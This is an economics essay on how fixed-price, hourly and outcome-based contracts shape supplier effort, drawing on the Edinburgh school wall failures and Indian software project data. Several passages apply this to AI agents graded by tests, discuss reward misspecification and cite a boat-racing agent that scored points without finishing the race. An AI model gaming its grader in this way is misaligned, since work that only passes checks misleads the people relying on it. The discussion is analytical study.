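# Fixed-price, time-and-materials and outcome-based contracts as incentive models for work delegated to AI agents

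## What each contract type pays for

A contract for outsourced work usually contains a statement of work, which lists what the supplier must deliver, and a rule for how much the buyer pays. Under a fixed-price contract, the buyer pays a set sum for the deliverable, whatever it costs the supplier to make. Under a time-and-materials contract, the buyer pays for hours worked and materials used, at agreed rates. Under an outcome-based contract, the buyer pays only when a defined result occurs. Economists treat the choice among these as a question of incentives, because each gives the supplier reason to behave differently, even when the statement of work is the same.

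Buyers now also delegate work to AI agents, language-model systems that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Often a grader (a test suite, another model or a person) decides whether the output counts as success. Such a task resembles a fixed-price job with an acceptance test, for which contracting theory predicts minimum compliance, meaning the supplier delivers only what the specification or the test demands. This prediction may not hold for AI agents, because a firm cuts corners to save its own money and an agent has none.

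### Payment tied to cost

Four common contract types differ mainly in one number. Let C be what the work costs the supplier, F a sum agreed in advance, and β the rate at which the buyer's payment rises with the cost:

payment = F + βC

*Free-Riding in Procurement Design* (Barbosa, 2009) gives this as the usual form of a procurement contract (with b and a for F and β) and sorts contracts by the size of β. At β = 0 the price is fixed. At β = 1 the contract is cost-plus with a fixed fee, so the buyer repays the whole cost and pays F as the fee. A target-cost contract, also called pain-gain sharing, has a β between 0 and 1, and the parties share savings and overruns against an agreed target. Barbosa's classification stops at 1, but hourly billing with a profit margin has a β above 1, because the buyer pays the supplier more than its cost for each extra hour.

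The supplier's profit is the payment minus the cost, or F − (1 − β)C. A supplier that spends one pound less therefore gains 1 − β pounds.

Take a job that should cost £80,000, and suppose the parties set every contract so that the supplier earns £8,000 if it does. The supplier could get by on £60,000 instead, or could spend £100,000. In thousands of pounds:

| Contract | Payment | Buyer pays if C is 60 / 80 / 100 | Supplier's profit if C is 60 / 80 / 100 |
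|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | 88 | 88 / 88 / 88 | 28 / 8 / −12 |
| Target cost, equal shares | 48 + 0.5C | 78 / 88 / 98 | 18 / 8 / −2 |
| Cost-plus, fixed fee | 8 + C | 68 / 88 / 108 | 8 / 8 / 8 |
| Hourly billing, 10% margin | 1.1C | 66 / 88 / 110 | 6 / 8 / 10 |

The supplier keeps all of the £20,000 saving under a fixed price, half under the shared target and none under cost-plus. Under hourly billing, the supplier loses £2,000 by making the saving. Barbosa's model also includes the effort of finding savings, which the supplier bears itself, so a cost-plus supplier has no reason to look for them.

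The table does not show how the supplier got down to £60,000. It may have found a better method, or it may have used thinner material where nobody will look, and the buyer pays the same fixed price either way. Economists call saving cost by lowering quality that the buyer cannot readily check "quality shading". The extra £20,000 could likewise be care that the buyer would gladly have paid for, or padding, which is more work than the job needs, done or reported because the supplier is paid for the amount of work. So β predicts which way spending will drift, but whether the buyer suffers depends on what the buyer can check.

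The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of an American space-launch contract with a target cost of $200 million, a target fee of $16 million and equal sharing of any difference from the target cost. If the contractor finishes at $190 million, its fee rises to $21 million, and at $210 million the fee falls to $11 million, which matches the formula with β = 0.5. Many such contracts also have a price ceiling, above which the contractor pays all further costs, so β drops to 0 and the payment no longer follows a single straight line.

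A single β doesn't fully describe hourly billing. Because the contract fixes the rate, the supplier gains both by billing more hours and by filling each hour with someone cheaper. To limit the use of cheaper staff, the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten American federal purchasing rules that agencies follow ahead of formal rulemaking, requires a separate rate for each category of labour, payable only for people who meet that category's qualifications. To limit the hours, it requires a ceiling price and government surveillance of the work, on the ground that such contracts offer "no positive profit incentive" for controlling cost. It bans contracts that pay cost plus a percentage of cost, the purest case of β above 1. A ceiling can still leave room to pad the hours. In the Congressional Research Service's example, a contractor charges $500,000 for labour and materials under a $700,000 ceiling,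 so it could have billed another $200,000 of hours and profited on each one.

One reason a buyer might still agree to a β near 1 is risk. If the £100,000 comes from bad luck, the fixed-price supplier in the table loses £12,000, and a supplier that fears this will ask for a larger F. Weitzman's *Efficient Incentive Contracts* (1980) shows that the best division of cost depends on how uncertain the cost is, how much the supplier dislikes risk and how far the supplier can control what it spends.

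The cost of writing the statement of work also matters. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) uses facts from private construction to model procurement in which the buyer must spend money to write a comprehensive design and renegotiating later is also costly. In the model, cost-plus contracts work better for more complex projects. Barbosa argues instead that buyers offer incentives that are too weak when one contractor serves many of them. Savings the contractor learns on one job lower its costs on the others, so no single buyer collects the full benefit of a strong incentive. If that is right, a law that forces buyers to use fixed prices can leave them better off, though by Barbosa's account Bajari and Tadelis wanted such rules withdrawn.

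An executive order of 30 April 2026 has since made fixed-price contracts the US federal default, to make costs more predictable and hold contractors accountable (Koses, *GSA RFO Deviation Part 16 Supplement 1*). Most civilian agencies now need written approval from the agency head to use other contract types for $10 million or more. Research and development contracts are exempt, and this is roughly where Bajari and Tadelis would expect fixed prices to work worst.

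### Payment by result or by rank

In an outcome-based contract, the payment does not depend on C. The buyer pays a price P if the result occurs and nothing if it does not. If P is £110,000 for the same job and the chance of success at the expected cost is 80 per cent, the supplier again expects £88,000 in revenue and £8,000 in profit. Spending another £20,000 on the work increases expected profit only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20/110, or about 18 percentage points, while cutting £20,000 increases it if the chance falls by less than that. The supplier therefore has a reason to spend only on work that makes the specified result more likely.

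A fixed-price contract resembles an outcome-based one because the supplier goes unpaid if the buyer rejects the work. They differ in how much of the result the supplier controls. A joiner working for a fixed price can be fairly sure of making a table to the agreed measurements, while a lawyer working on a no-win, no-fee basis cannot be sure how the judge will rule.

In a contest, several suppliers or several attempts compete, and the buyer pays for or uses only the one ranked best. With four equal entrants each spending £80,000, the prize must be £352,000 for each to expect the same £88,000. Together they spend £320,000, and the buyer keeps one piece of work. An entrant gains from spending another £20,000 if that raises its chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Payment depends only on whether the work ranks above the others on the judge's measure, not on how good it is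 in absolute terms.

### What the buyer cannot see, prove or foresee

Moral hazard arises when the buyer cannot see what the supplier does and their interests differ. A buyer who could see everything would have little need for incentives in the contract, because she could pay for good work and refuse to pay for bad. A Social Science Space explainer on the economists Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström gives the example of an employer who cannot monitor how hard an employee works and often has only the outcome to base pay on. The outcome is an imperfect measure of effort, since luck and shortcuts also affect it.

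A contract term can be enforced only if a court, an arbitrator or some other third party can check whether the supplier met it. Economists call this property verifiability. A buyer may see that software will be miserable to maintain and still have no way to prove a breach. Some contracts rely on judgement instead of proof. Under the American award-fee contract, intended for work too complex or uncertain for objective targets, a board of officials assesses the contractor and the government alone decides the fee. In the Congressional Research Service's illustration, a rating of "very good" earns 80 per cent of a $10 million pool. An award fee lets the buyer pay for qualities that no test could measure, but it also gives the contractor a reason to try to influence the board's impressions.

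Some terms are also missing because nobody wrote them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) defines a complete contract as an enforceable agreement that sets the supplier's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long regarded such a contract as practically impossible. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because the parties presumably did not mean the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. People fail to imagine what might happen, or find that it isn't worth writing everything down, and courts could not verify some of what they care about. They also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge decide once they know more.

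### What counts as payment for an AI agent

With an AI agent in the supplier's place, the word "payment" could refer to three separate things.

The money goes to the provider, the company that runs or sells the model or agent, and none of it reaches the model. A provider has to pay for staff, chips and electricity, so the formula applies to it about as well as to a building firm, and we can ask what value of β its price list implies.

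During training, developers score the model's behaviour and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. This reward resembles a wage only to a limited extent, because the model gives up nothing of its own to earn it and buys nothing with it. The score also leaves out C unless the developers include it, for instance by deducting points for wasted steps.

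An AI agent working on a task may see only its instructions and a grader, or a description of the grader. The instructions resemble a statement of work and the grader resembles an acceptance test, but passing need not bring the agent money or any further reward. If the agent still works as though passing were the only goal, the cause must be its instructions or its training.

With a human supplier, instructions, payment and learning from past work mostly encourage the same behaviour, because the same firm reads the statement of work, receives the money and learns from the last job. With an AI agent, these incentives can conflict. For example, the provider might earn more from long runs, while training rewards short ones and the customer's instructions don't mention run length.

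A fixed-price supplier stops at the specification because going further would cost it money. Without that cost, the argument predicts only indifference, so something else, such as training, must determine what an AI agent does. If two ways of doing a job earn the same score, training doesn't favour the better one, and if the worse way earns that score more reliably, training favours the worse way. That would produce minimum compliance, or something below it, even though the agent saves no money. By the same reasoning, a reward that happened to favour thoroughness would produce far more than the specification required.

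Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield drew an early parallel between contracts and rewards. They describe a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. It learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race. They argue that designers misspecify rewards for much the same reasons that people leave contracts incomplete. In both cases, people cannot think of every contingency, careful design takes a lot of work, and they do not know how to specify some of what they want. They call such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

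Contract economists warn against rewarding one part of a job because it is easy to measure while ignoring the rest. Teachers paid by test scores will teach to the test, and mechanics paid by completed repairs will mislead customers about which repairs they need. The buyer may do better with a weaker incentive on the measurable part, or with none. The same may hold when a designer rewards an AI system for fetching coffee and forgets that the task also includes not hurting anyone in the break room.

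They acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect. A human supplier has its own interests, whereas an AI system in principle has only the goal its designer gave it. On their account, the conflict begins when the stated reward differs from what the designer wanted, because the system then acts on the stated reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main argument is that law and custom fill the gaps in human contracts by, in effect, adding terms to them. In an example they borrow from Amodei and colleagues (2016), a robot is rewarded for moving boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover whose contract also covers only boxes will walk round the vase, because if she breaks it she may have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad name or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust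 solution for AI will need the same outside support, from systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count it as a loss. They concede that lawsuits and lost business seem hard to apply to a machine.

An AI agent lacks the human supplier's motive for shading quality, but it also isn't subject to the ordinary sanctions that keep shading in check. It may, however, have learned the custom better than the robot in the example, which had little beyond a reward function. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, which makes it fairly clear that people don't want their vases broken. The agent still may not follow the custom when it is graded only on the number of boxes, and coding tasks graded by tests offer a fairly direct way to find out whether it does.

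## Hidden defects in Edinburgh's school walls under fixed-price building contracts

On 29 January 2016, during a storm, about nine tonnes of masonry fell from a gable wall at Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh. The school had passed its acceptance checks about eleven years earlier and been in use since. Nobody was injured because the pupils had not yet arrived, but the masonry landed where children could easily have been standing. The city council commissioned an inquiry from John Cole, an architect, who published his *Report of the Independent Inquiry into the Construction of Edinburgh Schools* in February 2017.

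### What the inquiry found

The council had signed a contract of about thirty years with a private consortium, the Edinburgh Schools Partnership, which financed the schools, arranged their construction and then maintained them for an annual charge. This kind of public-private partnership is known in Britain as the Private Finance Initiative (PFI). The consortium hired Miller Construction under a design-and-build contract, in which one firm works out the detailed design and builds it for an agreed sum. β in the payment formula was therefore close to zero, so an extra hour spent on a wall cost the builder money and did not change what the council paid.

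The wall had two layers of masonry, called leaves, with a gap between them. An outer leaf cannot resist strong wind alone, so bricklayers set steel ties into the mortar of both leaves to make them act together. A tie works only if enough of it sits in the mortar on each side, and here the minimum was 50 millimetres. If the gap is wider than the drawings show, or the joints in the two leaves don't line up, a tie may barely reach the outer brickwork. Once the bricklayer has laid the next few courses, nobody can see how far the tie reaches.

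Cole found that the main cause of the collapse was poor construction. Ties were embedded less than the required 50 millimetres, particularly in the outer leaf, and the wind was not strong enough to bring down a properly built wall. He identified failures in the bricklaying, its direct supervision, and the quality assurance that the subcontractor and main contractor should have carried out to confirm that the wall was sound. The design-and-build contractor was ultimately responsible for all of this.

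Engineers then opened up walls at other schools in the same programme and found more missing or badly embedded ties, missing steel restraints and gaps in the fire-stopping. In April 2016 the council closed 17 schools, disrupting the education of more than 8,000 children. Cole noted that none of the 17 met the required specification. He took this as evidence that quality assurance had failed widely across several contractors and subcontractors, rather than that a single bricklayer had been careless.

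Cole did not blame private finance itself for the defects. He thought a well-managed, privately financed project could produce buildings of a very high standard if the parties followed best practice in checking design and construction. But he concluded that the way the parties in Edinburgh had used private finance increased the risk of poor work. The Construction Index's *Edinburgh school collapse revealed to have far reaching implications* gave a more favourable account of the procurement than Cole did. It reported that the procurement route and the financing had received "a clean bill of health", though it added that Cole found some contract conditions "surprising".

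He also had no similar schools built on cost-plus terms to compare with these. The case therefore shows that a fixed price, with private owners carrying the risk, did not prevent hidden defects, but it does not show whether bricklayers paid under some other contract would have embedded the ties properly.

### Why theory predicts minimum compliance

The standard prediction takes only a few lines to derive. Let v be the quality the buyer can check and h the quality she cannot. The buyer pays a fixed price P as long as v reaches a standard s, and the work costs the supplier c(v, h). The supplier's profit is

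P − c(v, h), provided that v is at least s.

Since P is fixed, the supplier maximises profit by minimising cost. Visible quality above s adds cost and earns nothing, so the supplier sets v equal to s. Hidden quality doesn't affect payment, so the supplier chooses the h that minimises c(s, h).

That h is usually above zero, because some care saves the supplier money. A wall with no ties might fall on the people building it, and very sloppy work has to be redone. But the supplier stops where extra care no longer saves money, while the buyer would pay for more.

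Suppose that, with visible quality at the standard, the job costs 70 + (h − 3)² in thousands of pounds, where h is hidden quality, and each unit of h is worth £4,000 to the buyer. The supplier chooses h = 3 and spends £70,000. Raising h to 5 would cost another £4,000 and be worth another £8,000 to the buyer. Both could gain by agreeing to the increase, but only if the buyer could tell whether she had received it.

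The derivation also shows that s is the standard the buyer checks, which may be lower than the one in the statement of work. In Edinburgh the specification required the ties to be embedded to a stated depth, but the builder delivered less and still passed. "Minimum compliance" is accurate here only if it means compliance with the acceptance check. Code graded by tests can have the same gap between what is specified and what is checked, because the tests cover some properties of a program and miss others.

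Sharing costs with the buyer does not by itself solve the problem. Under a contract that pays F + βC, the supplier bears 1 − β of the cost, so for any β below 1 its best choice is still h = 3. Bearing a smaller share matters once the supplier has another reason to care about hidden quality, such as a possible lawsuit. If each extra unit of h reduces the expected penalty for defects by £2,000, the fixed-price supplier raises h to 4. With costs shared equally, the supplier raises it to 5, because it pays only half the cost of the extra care. Under cost-plus, the supplier pays none of that cost, so even a small threat can lead it to take much more care than is worth the money to the buyer.

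So under a fixed price, the quality of the building depends more on every other restraint on the contractor. This is a weaker claim than saying that fixed prices cause bad building, and it fits fairly well with Cole's conclusion that the method could produce good schools if somebody checked the work.

### Paying more for the part that can be measured

In this derivation, the supplier's own costs determine hidden quality. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), showed how a buyer can lower it by rewarding visible work more strongly. They modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. On a flat wage, the worker still does a reasonable amount of every task, because they prefer some work to idleness or take pride in it. When the employer starts paying for one task, the effect on the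 others depends on whether the tasks compete for the worker's effort.

Take a bricklayer who can lay bricks or spend time setting ties, and suppose the employer counts only the bricks. Let b be effort on bricks, t effort on ties and w the bonus per unit of b. Suppose the bricklayer values each unit of either kind of work at 4, out of pride, and that the effort costs him ½b² + ½t² + ½bt. The last term makes the two tasks compete, since the more he does of one, the more tiring the other becomes. He balances the gain from each task against its cost, which gives:

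| Bonus per unit of bricklaying | Effort on bricks | Effort on ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 0 |

The bricklayer takes as much pride in his wall ties as before, but he is too busy laying bricks to set them well. An employer who looks only at the brick count will conclude that the bonus is a great success.

Holmström and Milgrom also worked out how large the bonus should be when the employer can't measure the second task at all. With B₁ and B₂ for the value of a little more effort on each task, the best bonus is

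w = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The C terms describe how effort gets harder as the worker does more. The important one is C₁₂, which measures how much harder one task becomes when the worker does more of the other. The numerator is the value of extra bricks minus the value of the tie-setting they displace. The denominator allows for risk, where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the noise in the measure, so the bonus should be smaller when the measure is noisier. In the bricklayer's case, C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half. If careful ties are worth twice as much as extra bricks, the numerator is zero and the employer should pay no bonus.

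C₁₂ can also have the opposite sign. If doing one task well makes the other easier, as planning a job properly might, paying for the measured task improves the unmeasured one too. In the model, strong incentives therefore aren't always harmful, and fixed-price projects at the Indian software firm in the next section could have higher quality.

This model is useful for AI agents because the distortion comes from competition for effort, even if the worker keeps none of the savings. An agent with a limited number of steps also has to divide them between work the grader measures and work it doesn't, so the prediction could hold even for a system with no costs of its own. It would not hold if the agent had enough steps to do both.

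### Cost cutting that the contract cannot rule out

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied a related question, who should run a public service, in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997). In their model, a manager can look for ways to cut costs and ways to improve quality. Some cost cuts damage quality in ways the parties could not describe in the contract beforehand. A private contractor can make such a cut without asking and keep the saving. A public employee needs the government's approval and keeps little or none of the saving, so she has less reason to look for cuts.

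Suppose a contractor finds a change that saves £10,000 but does £15,000 worth of harm to the people using the service. The contractor makes the change, though it leaves everyone together £5,000 worse off. "The Proper Scope of Government" uses prisons as its main example, since a private operator can save money by hiring cheaper, less experienced guards. It argues that the case for public provision is strongest where such harm is large and innovation in quality matters little. Severe corruption in government procurement strengthens that case further. Patronage and powerful unions inside government weaken it, as does a greater need for innovation, because a private contractor has a stronger incentive to find improvements it can charge for.

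Edinburgh fits this model only partly. The depth of a wall tie is easy to specify in a contract, and it had been specified. How attentively a foreman watches the bricklayers is much harder to specify, and a builder can economise on it without departing from the drawings. Cole's findings on supervision and quality assurance concern this second kind of work. He did not need to show that anybody decided to leave out ties to save money. Ties are so cheap that they would have been an odd thing to save on, and the available savings were in time and attention.

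Hart argued in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership* (2003) that under private finance, a party that both builds and runs a building has a reason to build well, because it will pay for bad construction later. This should have favoured the Edinburgh schools, and the Edinburgh Schools Partnership did face a repair bill when the defects came to light. But the bricklayers worked for subcontractors whose involvement ended when construction did, under a price the builder had already agreed. Combining construction and maintenance in one contract gave the consortium the right incentive, though the consortium would have had to watch the site closely to pass that incentive on to the bricklayers.

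### Evidence from other public works

Researchers have studied many public works contracts, but mostly by looking at delays and cost overruns, because governments record those. These are poor measures of hidden quality, since a builder who skimps on wall ties may well finish early and under budget.

Francesco Decarolis's *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening* (2014) examines what happened when Italian authorities changed how they awarded public works contracts. Many had used an average-bid rule, under which the contract went to the firm whose offer was closest to an average of the offers, excluding the extremes. Some, including Turin in 2003, switched to first-price auctions, in which the lowest bid wins. Decarolis compared the change in contracts at authorities that switched with the change over the same period at those that did not, which removes lasting differences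 between authorities and trends that affected them all. Winning prices fell after the switch, but cost overruns and delays got worse, so authorities lost part of what they had appeared to save.

Both auction formats led to a price agreed in advance, so the study compares ways of choosing the supplier and offers little evidence on how fixed prices compare with hourly payment. It does suggest that a firm can win with a very low price because it expects to recover the money later, by renegotiating or taking its time. No one inspected the finished roads and buildings for the study, so the effect on their quality remains open.

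There is stronger evidence from California that builders respond to what they are paid for. In *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (2011), Gregory Lewis and Patrick Bajari studied state highway contracts from 2003 to 2008. The state awarded some of them by a score that combined price with the promised number of days, and adjusted payment for early or late completion. These contracts finished 30 to 40 per cent faster than otherwise similar ones, and the gain to commuters exceeded the extra cost of procurement. Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests that builders may have sacrificed the durability of the road surface for speed, but we can't tell from completion times whether they did.

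Direct measurements of quality are harder to find. Benjamin Olken collected some for *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a field experiment on road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. He told a randomly chosen group of villages that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4 per cent. Independent engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material they contained, and Olken compared the estimated cost with what the villages had reported spending. The threat of an audit reduced the gap between the two by about eight percentage points.

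The experiment tested the part of the theory that deals with penalties, but it did not test fixed prices, because these roads were village projects and much of the missing money was probably stolen. People put more of the hidden material into a road when they expected somebody to check. But a good deal of money went missing even when an audit was certain, which suggests that auditors could not find or prove everything.

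*Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (2016), by Sean Lewis-Faupel and colleagues, compares regions of India and Indonesia before and after they adopted online tendering, which was introduced gradually. The form of payment did not change and the governments paid no less for the work, but roads improved in India, where independent quality ratings were available, and delays fell in Indonesia. Winning firms more often came from outside the region, and the researchers think better contractors had entered the bidding. A buyer who gets poor work under a fixed price may therefore have picked the wrong supplier, and switching to hourly billing would not fix that.

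These studies support the view that suppliers respond to rewards and checks, and that low prices can lead to problems later. None of them isolates the effect of a fixed price on the hidden quality of a building, so that claim rests more on theory than on evidence.

### Why the usual restraints failed

Most brick walls stay up, including most of those built for a fixed price, so something normally limits how far builders cut quality. The simplest possible explanation is inspection. Edinburgh's schools were supposed to go through several layers of it. The bricklaying subcontractor and the main contractor were meant to check their own work. The partnership had an interest in the result, and the project's independent certifier had to confirm that each school was ready before the council started paying for it. Building standards officers also had a role in enforcing the building regulations.

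The builders' own checks failed, and nobody else inspected the work closely enough to make up for it. The certifier was not required to watch the walls being built, and building standards officers visit only occasionally. The council did not keep its own clerk of works, a site inspector who answers to the client, and relied largely on the partnership to make sure the work was sound. This had some logic, since the council was paying the partnership to take on the risk of bad construction. But although the partnership could cover the cost of repairs, children would still be in danger if a wall was unsound. Cole recommended that public clients arrange their own independent inspections.

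The defects were also hard to catch because a wall tie stays visible for perhaps a few hours, and an inspector who comes at the end sees only the finished wall. For this kind of work, having one person on site during construction is more useful than collecting signatures at handover.

The consortium was liable for the repairs, but by the time it had to deal with them, Miller Construction had been sold to another building company, Galliford Try. Even a builder that expects to pay in full will give a distant penalty less weight. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, £1 due in eleven years is worth about 43p today, and less if the defect may never be found. Slow courts weaken the threat further. In *Court Efficiency and Procurement Performance* (2018), Decio Coviello and colleagues found that Italian public works had longer delays where the local courts were inefficient. They argue that public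 buyers in those areas avoid enforcing penalties because they don't want to end up in court.

Reputation has the same weakness, because it disciplines a supplier only when customers learn about bad work soon enough to take their business elsewhere, and in Edinburgh the schools looked fine for a decade. A buyer can find out sooner by inspecting the work, and can use the results to award the next job. Decarolis, Giancarlo Spagnolo and Riccardo Pacini studied an Italian utility that did this in *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2016). The company audited its contractors' sites for quality and safety and announced that the scores would count in future tenders. Compliance improved markedly after the announcement, before the scores had affected any awards, so the contractors had evidently been able to do better all along.

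Public scrutiny of the Edinburgh schools came later still, when the oldest of the defective walls had been standing for well over a decade. The Scottish Parliament's education committee held a short inquiry into the safety of school buildings in June 2017 (Scottish Parliament, *School infrastructure*, 2017). The council's auditors summarised Cole's findings in their annual report, which went before the full council that October (Audit Scotland, 2018).

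Professional norms should have worked earlier than any of these, since they don't depend on anyone being caught. A trained bricklayer knows what a tie is for. Such norms are probably the main reason buyers get sound work they could never have checked, and in the bricklayer example they are the only reason he sets any ties at all. In Edinburgh they failed across several firms and many sites. Cole could establish that the ties were wrong and that supervisors had missed the faults, but he couldn't tell from a hole cut in a wall ten years later whether the bricklayer had been hurried, badly trained or indifferent.

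## Fixed-price and time-and-materials projects at an Indian software firm

Software usually goes into use soon after delivery, and many of its faults show up quickly. A fixed-price supplier that has to repair those faults has a reason to avoid them. Anandasivam Gopal and Balaji Koka tested this idea in *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality* (2010), using 100 projects completed by a leading Indian software firm. They found higher quality under fixed-price contracts than under time-and-materials contracts, the opposite of what a buyer would expect if fixed-price suppliers cut quality to save money (quality shading). Higher quality was associated with higher profit margins only under fixed-price contracts.

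The paper is one of a series by Gopal and co-authors, each using data from a single leading Indian vendor. According to a table of earlier research in Fink and Lichtenstein's *Why Project Size Matters for Contract Choice in Software Development Outsourcing* (2014), the 2003 and 2008 papers use the same 93 projects, and the 2010 and 2012 papers use subsets of another set. The agreement among these four papers is therefore closer to two pieces of evidence than four.

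### Which projects got which contract

*Contracts in Offshore Software Development* (2003) examined what determines the type of contract and how that type affects the supplier's profit. An erratum by Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues gives the sample as 55 fixed-price and 38 time-and-materials contracts. According to Fink and Lichtenstein's summary, time-and-materials contracts were more common when requirements were uncertain, projects were large, and the firm expected trouble recruiting and keeping staff. They were also more profitable for the supplier.

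*On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* (Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan, 2008) examines whether a software firm should always ask to be paid by the hour. Fixed-price and hourly contracts attract different projects, so a plain comparison of their profits would mislead. The paper instead uses an endogenous switching regression, which models how each project came to have its contract and then fits a separate profit equation for each contract type, adjusting for unmeasured factors that influenced both the choice and the profit. The two equations can be used to estimate what a fixed-price project would have earned by the hour, and vice versa.

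The supplier did better with a fixed price on larger and longer projects with larger teams, and better with hourly billing when staff were likely to leave. Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan attribute this to the supplier knowing more than the buyer about its own abilities. For example, if the supplier can reuse old code that the buyer doesn't know about, it keeps the saving under a fixed price based on the buyer's estimate.

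Gopal and Koka give the fullest figures on the second set of projects in *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Governance*, a working paper from about 2009. They randomly sampled 120 projects that a Bangalore firm with about 5,000 employees had completed over two years, and obtained data on 105.

| Average per project | Fixed price (61) | Time and materials (44) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, in person-days | 1,133 | 744 |
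| Earlier projects for the same client | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Availability of trained staff, 1–5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Quality rating, 1–5 | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Profit, in the units of the firm's accounts | 246,880 | 102,021 |
| Standard deviation of profit | 648,642 | 186,143 |

Profit is revenue minus all costs, including overheads. The fixed-price projects made more profit on average, but they were about 50% larger. After Gopal and Koka controlled for effort, duration, team size and other differences, a fixed-price project made about 54,000 less profit than a time-and-materials project. Fixed-price profits also varied more than three times as much, as one would expect when the supplier pays for overruns.

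### How much better the fixed-price software was

Gopal and Koka measured quality by asking the supplier's business unit managers, who were responsible for a project's finances and usually dealt with the client. Each manager rated the software on five items, including reliability and operating cost, and the score is the average. They considered asking the clients, but thought that clients would find the quality of software hard to evaluate even after delivery. That was a sensible reason to ask someone else, but theory also predicts shading when clients find quality hard to evaluate.

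After controls for project size, staffing, changes in requirements and the client's experience, fixed-price projects scored 0.265 points higher than hourly ones. That is roughly half the standard deviation within each contract type, which was about 0.5. The gap is noticeable, but many hourly projects still scored higher than many fixed-price ones.

The projects were not assigned to contracts at random, so part of the gap could come from easier jobs getting fixed prices. Gopal and Koka checked for this with Heckman's two-stage correction. The first stage predicts each project's contract from what the parties knew when they signed. It also yields a term, λ, for unmeasured influences on the choice, such as a manager's private belief that a job would go smoothly. The second stage adds λ to the equation for quality. If such influences had also raised quality, the coefficient on λ should differ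 clearly from zero. It was 0.136 with a standard error of 0.179, and the estimated advantage of a fixed price rose slightly, to 0.306. So there is no clear sign that selection produced the result, as long as the model of contract choice, taken from the 2003 paper, is about right.

They also compared the ratings with defect records for the 46 projects that had them. Managers gave lower scores to software with more defects in acceptance testing and more requests for modification, which suggests that the ratings partly reflect quality. But in the same regression, among projects with equal numbers of defects and modification requests, managers rated the fixed-price ones 0.38 points higher. The software may have been better in ways that those counts miss, or managers may have rated fixed-price work more leniently. There is some reason to suspect leniency. Fink and Lichtenstein's table includes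 a study of 85 projects by Ramachandran and Gopal (2010), in which the risks managers anticipated biased their judgement of how well a project had kept to its budget and schedule, and the size of the bias depended on the contract type.

### Why paying for overruns can improve quality

The 2010 paper's explanation is that a fixed-price supplier pays for every hour of rework, so it has a reason to build the software properly the first time. It therefore puts better-trained people on fixed-price projects and sends the others to hourly jobs. A client can ask for particular skills in an hourly contract, but Gopal and Koka point out that the client can't easily verify them. Padding an hourly job with extra features and repeated work can also make the software worse.

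Data from the 105 projects partly support this account. Managers reported less difficulty finding and training suitable people on fixed-price projects, by about half a point on the five-point scale. Each one-point drop in difficulty was associated with quality ratings 0.15 points higher in the main regression and 0.31 points higher in the corrected one. By these estimates, staffing accounts for roughly a fifth to a third of the total quality advantage of fixed-price projects. The rest could come from more careful work by equally trained people or from generous ratings. The survey also measured staffing only indirectly, because it asked how hard it was to get trained people and did not record who worked on the project.

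Whether this incentive outweighs the temptation to shade depends mainly on when faults come to light. Suppose an hour of code review costs the supplier £60 and would prevent a fault that takes five hours, or £300, to repair. Let q be the probability that the fault appears while the supplier still has to repair it, either before acceptance or under a warranty. A fixed-price supplier pays for the review and for any repair, so it reviews the code if

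300q > 60, or q > 0.2.

If the supplier instead bills both activities by the hour with a 10 per cent margin, the review brings a profit of £6. Skipping it brings an expected profit of £30q from the repair, which is larger when q > 0.2. The threshold is the same as under the fixed price, but the incentives are reversed. When a fault will probably surface early, the fixed-price supplier does better to carry out the review, while the hourly supplier earns more by skipping it and billing for the repair. When a fault will probably stay hidden, the fixed-price supplier does better to skip the review, while the hourly supplier earns more by carrying it out.

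This leaves out reputation and pride, but it reconciles the software firm with the Edinburgh schools fairly well. A program that crashes in acceptance testing costs a fixed-price supplier money within weeks. For a wall tie in the schools, q was close to zero from the builder's point of view. A longer warranty or a better acceptance test raises q, but only for the faults it can reveal.

A provider of AI agents charging a fixed price per accepted task would be in a similar position to the software firm. It would pay for the computing used in every failed attempt, so it might choose a more capable model or check the output before delivery. The mechanism predicts how the provider will set up the work, but not how the agent will behave while doing it.

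### Informal cooperation

Gopal and Koka studied the 105 projects mainly to learn what happens outside the written contract. They asked business unit managers how flexible the parties had been over payment, warranties, testing, disputes and project management. Researchers call such informal adjustment relational governance. *The Asymmetric Benefits of Relational Flexibility* (2012), the published version of the working paper, uses the narrower word "flexibility".

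They predicted that flexibility would help the party carrying the contract's risk, on the outcome that party cared about most. Under hourly billing, the client carries the risk of a long, badly staffed project, so it would use a good relationship to get better people, less rework or a longer warranty. The supplier carries the risk under a fixed price and would use the relationship to get relief when the client changed its mind.

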